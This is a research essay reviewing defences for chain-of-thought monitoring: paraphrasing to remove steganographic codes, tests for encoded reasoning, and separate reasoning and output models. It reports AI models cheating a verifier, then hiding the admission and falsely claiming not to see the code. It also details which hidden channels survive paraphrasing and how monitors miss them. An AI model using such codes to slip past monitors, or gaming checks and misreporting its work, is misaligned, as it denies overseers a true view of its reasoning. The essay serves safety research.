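Rewording reasoning seems to do little harm to a rater's accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) asked two AI judges to find the faulty step in each of 285 records, before and after another model rewrote the reasoning at that step. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, both within the margin of error. Rewriting a whole chain of thought might do more harm than rewriting one step. The result also suggests that the original wording wasn't swaying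 these judges much, so paraphrasing had little influence to remove. Paraphrasing would matter more if a model had trained against the rater and learned which phrases earn a good score.

Neither placement helps when the reasoning is plainly stated but misleading, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the misleading meaning. The innocent-looking debugging that OpenAI's penalised model wrote would still look innocent after paraphrasing, and so would the evasive answers that got past Cundy and Gleave's lie detector. Models would also still have an incentive not to mention cheating, because a rater that penalises talk of cheating will penalise it in any wording.

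### Roger and Greenblatt's experiment

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) provides the main evidence that paraphrasing can destroy hidden messages. The paper first showed that encoded reasoning was possible by training GPT-3.5-Turbo to carry an intermediate result in innocuous-looking text and use it to work out which political opinion a user would want to hear. The model agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% when it had to answer without any intermediate steps. Similar text chosen at random gave no benefit, so the improvement came from the hidden information. Two of the six runs failed to learn the encoding, even with explicit training.

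Because the models of the time were so poor at hiding messages, Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against programs instead. An encoder program, which could call a language model, answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder program built for the same scheme tried to recover the bits. GPT-4 compared the quality of the answers before and after paraphrasing. If the programs hide information at least as well as a model could, the amount that survives paraphrasing is an upper bound on what a model could get through.

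Roger and Greenblatt assumed that the encoding schemes could not adapt to the paraphraser. They imagined a developer who first freezes the reasoning model's weights and then trains a paraphraser to handle that model's output. They therefore left out schemes that exploit the quirks of one paraphraser, since more training could remove those quirks. Their bound applies to a model that has never been trained against its paraphraser.

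The paraphraser must also be unable to read the hidden content. Because its job is to preserve meaning, it might preserve any hidden message it understood, perhaps deliberately if it had the same aims as the model. Most of the experiments therefore used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite text from the stronger GPT-4. But a weak paraphraser may miss important things, while one as capable as the reasoning model, such as a copy of it, might collude with it. Sheffield and colleagues also describe this dilemma. Roger and Greenblatt warn that rewriting could reduce quality too much if the best model in use becomes far more capable than the best trustworthy paraphraser.

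To measure capacity, the amount of information that gets through, they counted how often the decoder recovered the whole message. If the message has *n* bits and the decoder recovers it with frequency *f*, the estimated capacity is

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*)).

The formula assumes that when the decoder fails, it picks one of the wrong messages at random. Pure guessing gives a capacity of zero. If a 30-bit message gets through intact 5% of the time, the capacity is about 1.2 bits. Because the formula doesn't count partly recovered messages, it underestimates the true capacity, but two other estimation methods gave similar results.

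Before paraphrasing, some schemes carried several bits per answer without noticeably reducing its quality. After paraphrasing, nearly all carried less than 2 bits per answer, and only those that damaged quality most carried more than 1 bit. Roger and Greenblatt express the bound as 3 bits per kilobyte of text (about a thousand characters).

The bound assumes that something else penalises answers that look odd. Suppose a scheme hides *n* bits crudely, and the decoder and the paraphraser each spot the message independently with probability *q*. The message gets through if the decoder spots it and the paraphraser doesn't, so the capacity is about *nq*(1 − *q*). With *n* = 30 and *q* = 1/2, the capacity is 7.5 bits, well above the bound. A paraphraser alone is therefore a poor defence against conspicuous messages, but a separate check for suspicious text can catch many of them.

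### What three bits per kilobyte allow

Roger and Greenblatt's answers averaged about a thousand characters. Modern chains of thought are much longer. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) reports an average output of about 22,000 characters on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. At 3 bits per kilobyte, that much text could carry

22 × 3 = 66 bits

past the paraphraser. This is enough for 66 yes-or-no answers, or about eight characters of ordinary computer text.

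Roger and Greenblatt conclude that the bound makes encoded reasoning mostly useless. That seems right for long hidden calculations, which need to store many intermediate results. But a model needs only one bit to record that it is probably being tested, or that it has decided to cheat. The bound also rises with the length of the text, so an agent that writes a megabyte of reasoning over a long task could encode 3,000 bits at the same rate.

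Both figures are extrapolations from short, separate answers, and they cover only information that passes through the paraphraser. The model could hide far more in the text it writes between one rewrite and the next. Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of answers from Llama 2 7B, an open model, and their figures imply about 600 bits per kilobyte. This is a rough ceiling on what a scheme could hide in such text without making it statistically unusual, and it is 200 times the bound after paraphrasing. How often the paraphraser runs may therefore matter as much as how well it rewrites.

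### Codes that models have learned

In 2023 the researchers had to teach a model to encode its reasoning, but Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) found in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* that models could learn to do this from a penalty alone. They trained small models on reasoning tasks and penalised certain words in the chain of thought. The models learned to avoid many of these words while conveying the same information in other ways.

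On one task, Skaf and colleagues replaced part of the encoded reasoning with a fixed value. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance, so the model was using the code to reach its answer. OpenAI's experiment had not shown this for its penalised model. On another task, the model also encoded names that the penalty had never covered. But the monitor only searched for listed words, and in the main version of the first task only one of three training runs succeeded.

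Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, argue that a person could still follow the reasoning in that study, even though the word search missed it. They distinguish it from steganographic reasoning, in which a model works something out step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. A monitor that reads for meaning would catch openly strange reasoning, so developers need a paraphraser mainly for the steganographic kind.

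Hiding values that a model must compute as it goes is much harder to learn than hiding values it has been given. In one comparison, a model learned to hide given values within about a hundred steps of reinforcement learning. When it had to compute the values, it still encoded only 69% of them correctly after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%. Training on worked examples did better, but when it succeeded, it took 2.4 to 20 times as long as it did for simple hidden messages.

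The exception was a task with many arbitrary choices, where Schulz and colleagues got models to reason steganographically with every method they tried. A large model with knowledge of the encoding learned to use it even when it was rewarded only for its final answer. Schulz and colleagues warn that the records of AI agents at work contain many such choices.

These choices are also difficult for paraphrasers. Roger and Greenblatt note that a weak paraphraser may detect that a choice could carry information but be unable to find an alternative that works equally well. Code is especially hard to paraphrase because even a small change may break it. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a more aggressive paraphraser that replaces unexplained details with random alternatives. This would remove more hidden information but do more damage whenever a detail mattered for reasons the paraphraser couldn't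 identify.

### Channels that survive ordinary paraphrasing

A hidden message may survive ordinary paraphrasing if it doesn't depend on wording. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, tested such messages with four open models and two sets of questions. Each model hid short random messages, averaging between 4.4 and 6.4 bits, in its chains of thought, then paraphrased the chains without being told how the messages were hidden. The receiver still recovered between 30% and 99% of the messages in full, compared with 12% to 90% of comparable messages that depended on wording. The hidden messages had little effect on the models' final answers.

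In the best case, nearly all of a 4.4-bit message got through, more than twice the 2 bits per answer that Roger and Greenblatt measured. The texts may have been longer, so the rates per kilobyte aren't directly comparable. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat 3 bits per kilobyte as a general limit on hidden messages, since Roger and Greenblatt's bound covers only the schemes they thought of.

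Zhou and May then told the paraphraser what kind of feature carried the message and instructed it to remove that feature. They tested this on science questions with three of the models:

| Model | Messages recovered after ordinary paraphrasing | Messages recovered after targeted paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 92% | 20% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 89% | 20% |

After targeted paraphrasing, the receiver got 27% to 37% of the bits wrong. Guessing would get about half wrong, so the paraphraser blocked much of the channel but not all of it. Zhou and May tested this defence on only one form of the channel, and it requires a developer to know or guess what to remove.

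A paraphraser can also learn to expose a code instead of destroying it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use code words on a toy task. A similar model that didn't know the code got only 8% as much benefit from the reasoning as the first model did. They then trained a small paraphraser to close this gap without changing the first model's answers. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning useful to both models.

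This reverses Roger and Greenblatt's requirement, because the paraphraser succeeds by learning what the code conveys. A monitor can then read the content, and the model can still use it. But the researchers trained this paraphraser on a known code, with a task whose correct answers they could check. A developer who only suspects a code exists would first have to find a task on which the code makes a measurable difference.

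### Training with the paraphraser or adding it later

All of these tests used reasoning from models trained without the paraphraser. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) considers what would happen if models were trained with it. In a safety case, developers argue step by step that their system probably won't cause a catastrophe. If that argument depends on reading the chain of thought, they have to rule out encoded reasoning.

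Training with a paraphraser could stop reasoning from drifting away from ordinary language. If the paraphraser can't interpret the model's reasoning, its rewrite will probably lose part of the meaning, and the model will get more answers wrong. Training then favours reasoning that the paraphraser can reword accurately. This requires the paraphraser's weights to stay fixed, since otherwise both models could drift away from ordinary language together.

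But training reinforces anything that gets useful information through the rewriting, including a code that the paraphraser does not change. The paraphraser no longer moves second, so Roger and Greenblatt's bound no longer applies. Schulz cites an experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two models were trained to communicate secretly past a paraphraser and, with enough training, learned to do so.

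If developers add the paraphraser only at deployment, the model may still have developed a code during training for other reasons, but training won't have selected for a code that survives paraphrasing. Schulz suggests that if such a model performs as well with the paraphraser as without it, developers can be somewhat more confident that it isn't using encoded reasoning. If training without a paraphraser does produce encoded reasoning, he proposes training with one paraphraser and deploying with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that a code adapted to the first will fail with the second.

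The second paraphraser then plays the same role as a held-out detector and has the same weakness, which is that it can share blind spots with the first. Because both try to preserve meaning, a code that works through meaning could pass both. The effect of changing the paraphraser can also be unpredictable. When Zhou and May switched to MiMo-V2.5-Pro to paraphrase the other models' reasoning, recovery of hidden messages on mathematics problems fell by 38 percentage points for one model but rose by 29 for another. None of these models had trained against a paraphraser, so this doesn't test Schulz's proposal directly. But a different paraphraser isn't necessarily stricter, so a developer would have to measure whether the second one is.

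### The cost in accuracy and computing

In Roger and Greenblatt's experiments, paraphrasing hardly affected the quality of mathematical reasoning, but it reduced scores on a broad set of everyday requests by 8%. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4 added about 5% to the cost. It also added 50% to the time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

Those figures are for rewriting each answer once. Rewriting the whole chain of thought after every step would take far more computation. If a 22-kilobyte chain has 22 equal steps, the paraphraser has to rewrite 1 kilobyte after the first step, 2 after the second and so on, 253 kilobytes in total, or 11.5 times the length of the chain. The reasoning model also has to process the new text each time, because its stored activations were computed from the old version. Sheffield and colleagues expect that developers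 would use this sparingly, such as in important security applications. They also see reasons to read the original text, since the paraphraser may remove something true and revealing that the model didn't need for its answer.

Paraphrasing also lowers accuracy more when a model has to continue from the rewritten text. For finished outputs, *Reasoning or Fluency?* found that paraphrasing changed the accuracy of choosing among several answers by at most 0.2%. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models partway through problems they had already solved correctly, had another model paraphrase all the reasoning so far, and let the original model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, but paraphrasing lowered their accuracy and made their reasoning shorter.

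Accuracy seems to have fallen mainly because the paraphraser removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". These add almost nothing to the content, but they prompt a model to go back and look for mistakes. Random characters and unrelated text triggered more doubt and made the reasoning much longer. A developer could tell the paraphraser to keep expressions of doubt, but anything the paraphraser always keeps can be used in a code. Training the model to work from paraphrased text might also recover some of the accuracy, at the risk of teaching it to get around the paraphraser. Because accuracy can fall even when a model has hidden nothing, a fall after paraphrasing is weak evidence of encoded reasoning.

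## Testing for hidden reasoning by training on paraphrases

A model may do worse with paraphrased reasoning simply because the text is unfamiliar. Developers can separate this effect from the loss of a hidden code by training one copy of a model to reason in the original text and another to reason in paraphrases, then comparing their accuracy. Fabien Roger, who co-authored the 2023 study of paraphrasing, reports such a test in Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025). The "scratchpad" is the chain of thought.

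Roger started with 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved mathematical problems correctly. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased them. Roger then took the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had learned to predict text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned one copy to imitate the original chains and another to imitate the paraphrases. In the test, each copy wrote its entire chain of thought without a paraphraser.

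If the original model did part of its work in formatting, for example by using a bulleted list to record a 0 and a numbered list to record a 1, the copy trained on paraphrases would not learn that part and should solve fewer problems. The two copies' accuracy was very close over 1,500 answers to competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Roger concludes that encoded reasoning plays no significant role in how this model solves such problems.

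A more direct test would paraphrase each paragraph as soon as the model wrote it, before the model could use anything hidden there. As a first step, Roger asked the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, and this alone, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points. The format already distracted the model, so any further loss from paraphrasing would have been hard to interpret. Fine-tuning mostly avoids this problem because each copy of the model gets used to its own style.

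### The controls

Some styles are also harder for a base model to imitate than others, so Roger told the paraphraser to use common formatting and follow rules that standardised the text. In the published examples, the paraphraser often replaces the model's various ways of changing course with the stock phrase "This is wrong. Let's try something different." About 10% of paraphrases were at least 25% longer or shorter than the original, and Roger dropped these paraphrases and their originals from the comparison.

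In another version of the experiment, Roger cut each chain into chunks and paraphrased them with a slightly different prompt, which made the style less consistent. Copies, especially small ones, did worse when trained on these paraphrases. The chunked paraphrases may have removed more hidden information, or they may just have been harder to imitate. The comparison is also inexact because Roger did not filter these paraphrases by length.

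Four weaker base models were much less accurate than the Claude 3.7 Sonnet base model, and their accuracy was similar whether they learned from originals or paraphrases. For one of them, Roger also deleted words at random from both kinds of text. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it much more, but the drops were about the same for originals and paraphrases. If the originals contained a fragile code, deletions should have lowered accuracy more for originals than for paraphrases. But Roger calls this result ambiguous, since base models struggle to imitate badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

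Two further controls tested whether the reasoning mattered. Roger trained one copy to answer with an empty chain of thought and another to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, which gives a model more opportunities to compute but no information about the problem. Both copies did poorly, which suggests that the content of the reasoning helped. Two copies that ignored their chains of thought would also have scored alike, whatever the paraphraser had removed.

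### From a small gap to a bound

The paraphraser did not have to be perfect for the result to be informative. Roger argued that it had standardised the text so much, and added so much random variation, that it must have broken at least 20% of any link between wording and hidden content. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the link that is broken, then

accuracy due to hidden reasoning ≤ gap between the copies / 0.2 = 5 × gap.

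Roger put this bound at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Having a chain of thought added more than 50 points, so hidden reasoning could account for at most about a seventh of the benefit. Roger would be very worried by a gap of 5 points in a future model, because the bound would then be 25 points, or about half of the benefit.

The bound is imprecise. If each copy answered 80% of the problems correctly and their errors were independent, the margin of error on the gap would be about 3 points. The result would then be compatible with a true gap of 4 points, which would raise the bound to 20 points. Giving both copies the same problems would narrow the margin. Roger also acknowledges that a small amount of visible reasoning might provide most of the benefit. In that case, a model could hide much of its reasoning without this showing in the accuracy figures.

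### Codes that survive the rewriting

Roger based the 20% figure on how the paraphrases looked. In the paper where they trained a paraphraser to expose code words, Anwar and colleagues also planted known codes to measure what a paraphraser removes. They fine-tuned an open Qwen model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an application from its summary. The correct decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which each summary signalled through one of six codes. Before paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision 100% of the time with every code.

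They then paraphrased the summaries with two different prompts. One was adapted from Roger's, and the other told the paraphraser to disrupt every possible hidden signal:

| What carried the signal | Accuracy after the prompt based on Roger's | Accuracy after the aggressive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
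| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| A neutral summary or one that invented missing risk information | 100% | 95% |
| A favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. If the signal is measured as accuracy above that level, the prompt based on Roger's destroyed all of the signal in the choice between active and passive voice, about a third in the choice between "employment" and "job", and at most 8% in each of the other four codes. Roger's assumption of 20% would therefore have held for two of the six codes.

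A better prompt would not solve the problem for codes carried by the meaning of the text. The aggressive prompt weakened the codes in formatting and word choice, but it damaged the content of 16% of the summaries. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses. If a copy trained on such paraphrases did worse, the cause could be the loss of either a code or ordinary facts.

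Anwar and colleagues object that a null result (no gap between the copies) is just as ambiguous, because it could mean either that there is no code or that the paraphraser failed to remove one. They call the test a poor way to look for encoded reasoning. That seems a little too harsh, because a null result is still some evidence against a code, and the evidence is stronger when the paraphraser misses fewer codes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of relying on encoded reasoning before the test, and the test never finds a gap when there is no code. If the paraphraser misses four codes out of six, a null result lowers the chance to about 7%. If it misses one in ten, the chance falls to about 1%.

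The miss rate in the loan experiment may not apply to Roger's test. As Anwar and colleagues note, codes that emerge during training may be messier and easier to disrupt than planted ones, and mathematics probably leaves less room than loan summaries for codes based on meaning. Their paraphraser was also a fairly small open model. But Roger did not run his test on a model known to use a code, so the test's miss rate is unknown.

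The test can also miss a code that the paraphraser removes. If the copy trained on the original chains has too few examples to learn the code, it will score about the same as the copy trained on paraphrases. The model that wrote the chains would then do better than both, but it might do so even without a code because it had far more training.

### How Anthropic used the test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a repeat of the test with 11,000 mathematical chains of thought from the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrased them, using a new prompt that made it copy large chunks of text less often than Roger's paraphraser had. The two trained copies got very similar scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each question. Anthropic concludes that, on mathematical tasks, people can probably understand most of the information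 the model draws from its reasoning.

The chains came from a nearly final version of Opus 4.6, because the test takes a lot of computing. Anthropic expects any encoded reasoning to develop gradually, and most of the reinforcement learning was already complete.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for the same model uses this result to support the argument that any secret plan the model doesn't write down legibly would have to be fairly simple. Anthropic accepts that the model may leave important facts out of its reasoning but argues, like Korbak and colleagues, that long step-by-step reasoning has to pass through the text. The model did benefit slightly from filler text such as "1 2 3", but Anthropic says that this helps almost entirely with calculations that can run in parallel.

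The argument holds only if the results of a test in mathematics also apply to sabotage. Anthropic is optimistic about this because mathematics is among the subjects where step-by-step reasoning should help most. That makes sense if models develop codes for efficiency, but it is much less convincing if they develop them to conceal something, since a model solving an equation has nothing to conceal. The models in Skaf and colleagues' experiment developed codes to avoid a penalty on certain words. Anthropic says it doesn't train models in ways that directly encourage their reasoning to look any particular way, but the accidental leaks of reasoning into the reward make this less reassuring.

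Opus 4.6 also became better at hiding a secret task, without any sign that it used a code. On SHADE-Arena, it mentioned the task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic repeated the paraphrase test for Claude Mythos Preview and again judged encoded reasoning unlikely, but warned that the model's written reasoning might still leave out information a monitor needs. Anthropic says the later Claude Mythos 5.1 is among the models best able to control what appears in their reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

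### A cheaper measure

Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a measure that developers could run repeatedly during training. It needs no fine-tuned copies. After a model has written a chain of thought and an answer, another model paraphrases the chain. Let *p* be the probability that the first model gives its answer after the original chain, and *p*′ the probability that it gives the same answer after the paraphrase. The chain's paraphrasability is

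(log *p*′ − log *p*) / −(log *p*′ + log *p*).

This is zero if paraphrasing makes no difference, and it approaches −1 as the answer becomes impossible after paraphrasing.

Liu and colleagues tested the measure on models they had taught to use a code. They chose three kinds of puzzle, such as counting the business days between two dates, that a small model rarely solved without a chain of thought. They fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,000 examples of each kind in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and important terms with other words. Paraphrasability fell further in these models than in models trained on ordinary reasoning, so the measure can detect at least some codes. A different paraphraser gave similar scores.

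But the signal was clearest early in training and tended to weaken later, especially on a puzzle about finding the largest island in a grid. This may be partly because the encoded models had trouble staying accurate. A developer who saw only the later scores might wrongly conclude that the reasoning had become more readable. The codebook also made the text obviously strange, so these results don't show how well the measure would detect a code hidden in normal-looking prose.

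The score is very sensitive to small changes in near-certain answers. A fall in probability from 99% to 95% gives a score of −0.67, while a much larger fall, from 50% to 10%, gives only −0.54. Developers should therefore look at the two probabilities as well as the score.

The measure also paraphrases only finished reasoning, so it would miss a model that encoded its reasoning and then stated its result in plain words. Roger's test is more likely to catch this, because the copy trained on paraphrases has to reach the result without the encoded steps.

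### What a paraphraser has to prevent

The need for a paraphraser depends partly on how easily models learn to reason in a hidden code. In September 2026, Schulz and colleagues found that models learn to hide messages more easily than reasoning, even when given only instructions and examples, without training. Several models could hide given values in ordinary answers without making a monitor suspicious. When they had to compute the values as they went, they encoded the first few correctly and the rest no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, without using the code to reason.

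Fine-tuning on correct examples did not always help. GPT-OSS-120B learned to hide values it was given in about 1,000 steps, but after 10,000 steps it correctly encoded only 39% of the values it had to compute, where guessing would give 33%. Schulz and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that hidden reasoning requires a model to do too much in a single pass through its layers, because it has to read its last hidden value, compute the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary text.

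The difficulty makes encoded reasoning less likely to have developed. But it also makes a copy trained on 10,000 examples more likely to fail to learn a code that had developed, in which case Roger's test would show no gap.

Models did learn hidden reasoning on one task, a packing puzzle. A model tries several combinations of weighted items and reports the best, and its arbitrary choice of the first few items can encode a number. Given only instructions and examples, GPT-5.5 correctly tracked a hidden value through 24 steps, which none of the other eight models did. It solved the hidden problem 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote no reasoning. Schulz and colleagues changed one encoded value in models trained to use a code. Beyond the first few steps, the models either carried the error forward or lost track, which suggests that they were reasoning through the code.

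The codes that models struggled to reason in mostly used capital letters, spacing and other formatting, which a thorough paraphraser could remove. Paraphrasing would probably do little against the packing code, because that code is in the combinations.

Current models writing ordinary prose seem to do fairly little hidden reasoning that a paraphraser could prevent. The larger risks are short messages, which are easy to learn and can partly survive paraphrasing, and omissions, which need no code. This makes it hard to justify paraphrasing all of a model's reasoning in everyday use. Testing each new model makes more sense, provided that developers also plant known codes to measure how many the test misses. The results may not stay reassuring, because Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on small and medium-sized models, and within each setting the more capable models were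 the ones that learned to reason in code.

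## Training the reasoning model and the output model separately

When the same weights write both the reasoning and the answer, penalties on the answer can also affect the reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore start leaving things out even if developers never reward or penalise it directly. One response is to use one model for the reasoning and another for the answer.

### Kokotajlo's proposal

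Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, proposed using two models with separate weights, a reasoning model called the "shoggoth" and an output model called the "face". (Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.) The shoggoth reasons in whatever way gets the task done, and developers never train it to make its reasoning look acceptable. The face reads that reasoning and writes the answer. Developers apply penalties for tone and forbidden content only to the face. Researchers also call the pair "mind" and "face".

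Kokotajlo returned to the idea in March 2025, in comments on OpenAI's experiment, *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*. He argued that developers can reward good reasoning steps or good results but shouldn't reward both. Rewarding only approved reasoning mostly teaches a model to imitate its teacher, which he considers fairly safe but unlikely to produce the best models. Rewarding only results produces a lot of reward hacking, but developers can see it in the chain of thought. Training on both gives a model an incentive to hack and to hide the hacking. He wanted researchers to repeat OpenAI's experiment with the shoggoth and face, and also with a paraphraser.

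One commenter argued that rewarding steps is not safe on its own, because a model can use an early step to set up a reward for a later one. The commenter suggested reinforcing each step without regard to later steps, and letting the model reason privately before it presents each step for checking. This amounts to repeating Kokotajlo's split at every step.

The split is meant for training in which developers penalise only the answer, not the chain of thought as OpenAI did.

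### Penalising the output alone

*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether penalizing a model's output also changes its reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles. They gave it 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted a penalty that depended only on the output.

In one puzzle, the model learns which objects set off a detector (here a device in the puzzle, not a monitor) and works out whether a new object will. It then answers with a short explanation. The penalty for using the word "detector" in the output was

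min(*an*, *b*),

where *n* is the number of uses, *a* the charge for each and *b* the maximum. The word also became rarer in the chain of thought, and in some runs it disappeared.

In the other task, the model could pass only by cheating. It was supposed to find the size of the largest island in a grid of 0s and 1s and submit it to a program, `verifier.py`, through a terminal. The researchers had added a random nonzero number to the answer stored in a variable called `GROUND_TRUTH`, so the right answer failed. To pass, the model had to look up the stored answer or edit the program. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning too, but the model passed as often as before.

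This is weak evidence of obfuscation. The LessWrong copy of *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT research note* has a longer discussion, with samples of the reasoning. The model usually replaced "ground truth" with "answer", writing for instance that the verifier was expecting the answer 22. A word search would miss that, but a person or a language model would understand it. Tomek Korbak also pointed out that training could have made the phrase less likely everywhere, which wouldn't hide anything more complicated. The researchers agreed that this was a strong reason to be sceptical of the word penalties in isolation.

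They had added a second kind of penalty partly for this reason. GPT-4.1-mini read the model's explanations of its commands, but not the commands or the chain of thought, and penalised explanations that left no doubt that the model was reading the verifier's code. Early in training, the chain of thought openly mentioned the code and the value of `GROUND_TRUTH`. Later, the model went back to the grid and didn't mention the verifier. In its output, it often claimed it couldn't see the code in the same turn that it read the code.

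Here the text omits the admission instead of rewording it, so a better reader could not recover it. The judge also scored the chains of thought, without affecting the reward, and the average penalty they would have received fell from about 0.32 to about 0.13. An honest answer could not pass, so the pass rate is nearly a direct measure of cheating. It was 82.6% with the penalty and 93.8% without it. The penalty therefore reduced cheating by about an eighth, but it reduced admissions in the reasoning by more than half.

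lukemarks and colleagues then tried a simple version of Kokotajlo's proposal, training one model to write the chain of thought and another to write the output. In the detector puzzle, this sometimes kept the word in the reasoning, but the results varied a lot between runs. In the terminal task, "ground truth" was more common in the reasoning than in the penalised single-model runs in 5 of 10 runs. That is better than it sounds, because the single models had almost stopped using the phrase. Still, separation made no such difference in the other five. The note reports this comparison only for the word penalties, so it doesn't show whether separate models would have kept the more important admissions that disappeared under the judge.

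### The term that remains

The researchers used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and its formula shows why separate weights are not enough. Write *x* for the task, *z* for the chain of thought and *y* for the output. Let *r* be the reward for the task and *k* the penalty on the output, so that the total reward is *r* − *k*. The probability of producing both texts is π(*z* | *x*) × π(*y* | *x*, *z*), and its logarithm is a sum. After each attempt, REINFORCE therefore changes a single model's weights in proportion to

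(*r* − *k*) × [∇ log π(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log π(*y* | *x*, *z*)].

Each ∇ (gradient) is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of that text. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

The second gradient, which trains the output, changes the same weights that produce the chain of thought. A model that learns not to use a word in its answers may therefore stop using it in its reasoning, an effect lukemarks and colleagues call parametric feedback spillover.

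Now give the reasoning model weights θ and the output model weights φ. The updates become

change in θ ∝ (*r* − *k*) × ∇ log π_θ(*z* | *x*)

change in φ ∝ (*r* − *k*) × ∇ log π_φ(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The output's gradient no longer affects the reasoning model, but the output penalty *k* still appears in the first line. The term −*k* × ∇ log π_θ(*z* | *x*) makes a chain of thought less likely whenever the output that followed it was penalized. The researchers call this conditional feedback spillover. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning as effectively a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer. If part of the reward depends on how the answer looks, reasoning that avoids an awkward subject is useful for earning that reward.

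Suppose, for illustration, the output model uses a penalised word in 80% of outputs when the reasoning contains it and in 20% when it doesn't, and each output with the word receives a penalty of 0.5. The average penalty is then 0.40 for reasoning with the word and 0.10 for reasoning without it. Even if both kinds of reasoning solve the task equally often, training favours the kind that leaves the word out.

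This pressure depends on the reasoning influencing the output model. If every chain of thought led to the same average penalty, the term would average out to zero. The pressure should also fade as the output model learns to avoid the word. Once it uses the word in only 5% of outputs after one kind of reasoning and 1% after the other, the difference in average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.02. The outcome may therefore depend on which model adapts first. If the reasoning model drops the word before the output model learns to avoid it, nothing in the reward brings the word back. This may be one reason separation helped in only some runs, though the researchers didn't test it.

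### Withholding the penalty

In the LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers proposes removing *k* from the reasoning model's update:

change in θ ∝ *r* × ∇ log π_θ(*z* | *x*)

change in φ ∝ (*r* − *k*) × ∇ log π_φ(*y* | *x*, *z*).

The reasoning model now learns only from success at the task. In the invented example, both kinds of reasoning earn the same. Developers could make this change with a single model too, but the penalty would still reach the shared weights through the output's gradient:

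| Set-up | Learning to write better outputs changes the reasoning model's weights | Reasoning pays for the output's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One model, full reward | yes | yes |
| One model, penalty withheld from the reasoning | yes | no |
| Two models, full reward for both | no | yes |
| Two models, penalty withheld from the reasoning model | no | no |

The last row is closest to what Kokotajlo wanted. The version in the note matches the third row, so it again mixed the two kinds of feedback in the reasoning model.

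Separate training requires developers to know which part of the reward is the penalty. This is easy when unit tests score the code and a filter scores the language. It is much harder in ordinary chat training, where a person who prefers one answer may not know how much of that preference comes from the answer's content and how much from its style. A reward model trained on these preferences combines both in a single score.

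The task reward *r* could also put some pressure on the reasoning model to hide its plans. If heavy penalties make the output model less likely to look at the verifier's code when the reasoning openly plans to, the output model will submit the honest answer instead and fail. Reasoning that hid the plan would have succeeded more often, so the task reward alone would train the reasoning model to hide it. This pressure is less direct than the original one, and experiments are needed to show how much it matters.

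As a less resource-intensive measure, Korbak suggested giving the chain of thought and the output separate vocabularies. A model has weights for each word in its vocabulary, so training that made "detector" less likely in answers would leave the weights for "detector" in the reasoning vocabulary unchanged. This should help most with penalties on particular words, because the two kinds of text would still share the rest of the network.

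Developers can also train the models one after the other. Kim and Lee (2026) did this for a different purpose in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They wanted solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check, but training one model to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check tends to make it less accurate. They first trained a "solver", based on Llama 2 7B, only to get the right answer. Then they froze it and trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for the weaker model.

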